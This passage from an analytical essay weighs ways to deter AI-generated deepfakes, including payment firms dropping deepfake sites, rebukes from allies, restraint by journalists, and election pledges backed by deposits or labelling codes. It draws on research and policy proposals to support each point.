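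Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that among many users and sites "awareness exists, but deterrence does not". They found no evidence that the forums were removing material. Most of the people involved post anonymously or under invented names, so they faced almost no threat to their reputations. If they also expected no prosecutions, both penalties in the formula were close to zero. The study measured responses to the announcement of a law, and active enforcement could still produce a different result.

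### Suppliers that have something to lose

MrDeepfakes said it closed because a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. Nobody has confirmed that the new law prompted the provider's decision, but the case shows how pressure on an intermediary works. An intermediary is a business an actor needs to reach its audience, such as a platform, an app store, a broadcaster or a payment firm. It usually has many customers and earns little from each, so shaming it can work even when shaming the actor doesn't.

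Suppose a payment firm earns 0.05 from a site that sells fake nudes and would face a net audience reaction of −3.8, the same as the illustrative company, if the press reported it. The firm is better off dropping the site once the chance of exposure passes about 1.3%. This is true even if no amount of publicity would shame the site's owner.

Payment firms also withdrew from Civitai, a platform for sharing AI image models that people had long used to make fake sexual images of real people. The platform changed its policies as legal scrutiny grew, but it turned to cryptocurrency payments. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite other research in which site owners replaced lost income by turning to less scrupulous advertising networks.

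Users also move to other sites. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. In 2018, two large sites for sex advertisements closed shortly after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, advertisements and visits rose on sites outside American jurisdiction.

Intermediaries can quickly shut a particular site, but they rarely end the activity. Closing one outlet may be enough when the actor needs a large audience. People who swap fake nudes can move to an obscure forum, but a campaign that lost its television slots or its main social media account couldn't replace them there. But the intermediaries that matter most to politicians are the least willing or able to act. Apple and Google kept X and Grok in their app stores throughout the January scandal, and federal law bars American broadcasters from censoring advertisements in which candidates appear.

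Platforms can also fail to act on faked content. *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Bentzen, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Facebook's own oversight board criticised the platform for failing to label and remove a faked recording of Iraqi Kurdish politicians who seemed to be discussing election rigging. Iraq had no rules on AI-made content, so voters there depended on the platforms. Relying on private companies also risks censorship, because a payment firm that wants to avoid trouble can drop a lawful satirist as easily as an abuser and does not have to give either a hearing.

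### Rebukes from the actor's own side

In the politician example, supporters add 2.4 to the net audience reaction and everyone else subtracts 1.2. With a 0.9 chance of exposure, he would no longer gain from the breach if critics on his own side made supporters nearly indifferent to it, lowering their reaction from +4 to about +0.1. With a 0.2 chance, supporters' reaction would have to fall below −6. Whether criticism from allies deters him therefore depends on publicity, which opponents can supply.

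Experiments suggest that people listen more to their own group. The political scientist Kevin Munger used Twitter accounts he controlled to rebuke white men who had aimed a racist slur at other users. He varied whether each account seemed to belong to a white or black man and how many followers it had. The men used the slur significantly less after a rebuke from a white man with many followers. Adam Berinsky, another political scientist, studied rumours about the 2010 American health reform. He found that a denial from an unlikely source, such as a Republican politician who rejects a rumour that hurts Democrats, can persuade people in either party.

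Neither experiment tested a politician who fakes images. The closest real case is the video of the Obamas, which the White House deleted after Republican senators objected, though Trump may have backed down only on that post.

Allies willing to speak out are hard to find. Rochelle Terman observes that criticising a friend is risky, and this is just as true inside a party, where the critic needs the same voters as the leader. Supporters who already distrust the establishment may also decide that a senator who objects belongs to it. Rebukes from someone they consider one of their own, such as a popular local activist or a retired leader, might work better, but this is a guess based on Munger's result.

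### Saying less about a fake

Journalists who ignore a provocation reduce the politician's reward, but they can't deter him while he benefits from the breach in ways that don't depend on attention. If the benefit came entirely from attention, so that *B* fell along with *p*, ignoring him would be a much stronger deterrent. When a fake is meant to deceive voters, the politician gains nothing from its exposure, so ignoring it only makes it more useful to him.

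The same silence would completely remove the deterrent for the illustrative company, which stops only when exposure is likely enough. A newsroom that stops reporting on AI misuse to avoid rewarding provocateurs would therefore also protect the firms that fear its coverage. It would have to judge each actor separately, and the best guide is probably how that actor responded to earlier exposure.

Evidence supports restraint in how journalists report fakes. Berinsky found that merely repeating a rumour made it more powerful, which he attributed to familiarity. A report that leads with what really happened and describes the fake in words, without embedding the picture, should therefore spread it less than one that reprints the picture under a disapproving headline.

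Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro faced a similar choice about the forums. They named 4chan because it is already famous. They withheld the names of the other two because publicity could send visitors there and improve the sites' search rankings, though verified researchers can ask for them. The formula's measure of exposure combines the chance that an actor's potential audience hears of the breach with the chance that someone with power over the actor does. This way of handling the names separates them. The British regulator Ofcom had already sent formal notices to 4chan and one of the unnamed sites, and it did not need the public to know the unnamed site's name to do so.

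The strongest objection to reputable newspapers' silence about fakes comes from the victims. A woman whose classmates have passed around a fake picture of her may want people to know that it is false, and a candidate can't leave an invented quotation unanswered in the last week of a race. Silence also does nothing to stop supporters from sharing a fake among themselves, where nobody corrects it. Reporters can justify silence most easily when a fake has reached few people and targets no one in particular.

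### Pledges with a price

Besides independent audits, the Brennan Center wants future accords on AI and elections to include detailed reporting requirements, and wants civil society groups to help write them. Just Security adds that companies should publish how often they enforce their policies and how accurate their automated decisions are, as recommended by the Santa Clara Principles, a set of transparency standards for social media companies. These changes would raise *p* for a company that breaks its word but would have little effect on an actor whose *R* is zero or positive. Neither proposal includes a financial penalty.

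A deposit could restrain signatories. Each would pay money into a fund and lose it if an independent panel found a breach. If the panel caught half of all breaches, the illustrative politician would keep the promise only if he had more than about 4.2 at stake. Unlike a state fine, this would be a penalty he had agreed to, so it would be harder for him to call it persecution and more likely to survive a free-speech challenge.

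He would refuse to sign. Breaking the norm outside the pledge is worth 2.08 to him, so he would join only if membership were worth more. A deposit would at least make signatures informative, because a party that planned to use fakes would lose money by joining, and voters could draw conclusions from a party's refusal to sign. But voters who do not punish a party for faked videos are unlikely to punish it for failing to pay a deposit.

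The remaining option is to make refusal burdensome. The EU has done this for AI companies and other professional users through a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI content, which is backed by a binding legal duty. Once the authorities approve the code, signatories can use it to show that they comply, while non-signatories must prove that their own measures protect people equally well, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026). More than 180 organisations had signed by early August.

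A parliament could offer parties a similar bargain by tying public campaign money or free broadcasting time to a labelling pledge with audits. Parties that rely on small donations could still decline, and the panel that rules on breaches would have to be independent of the governing majority.
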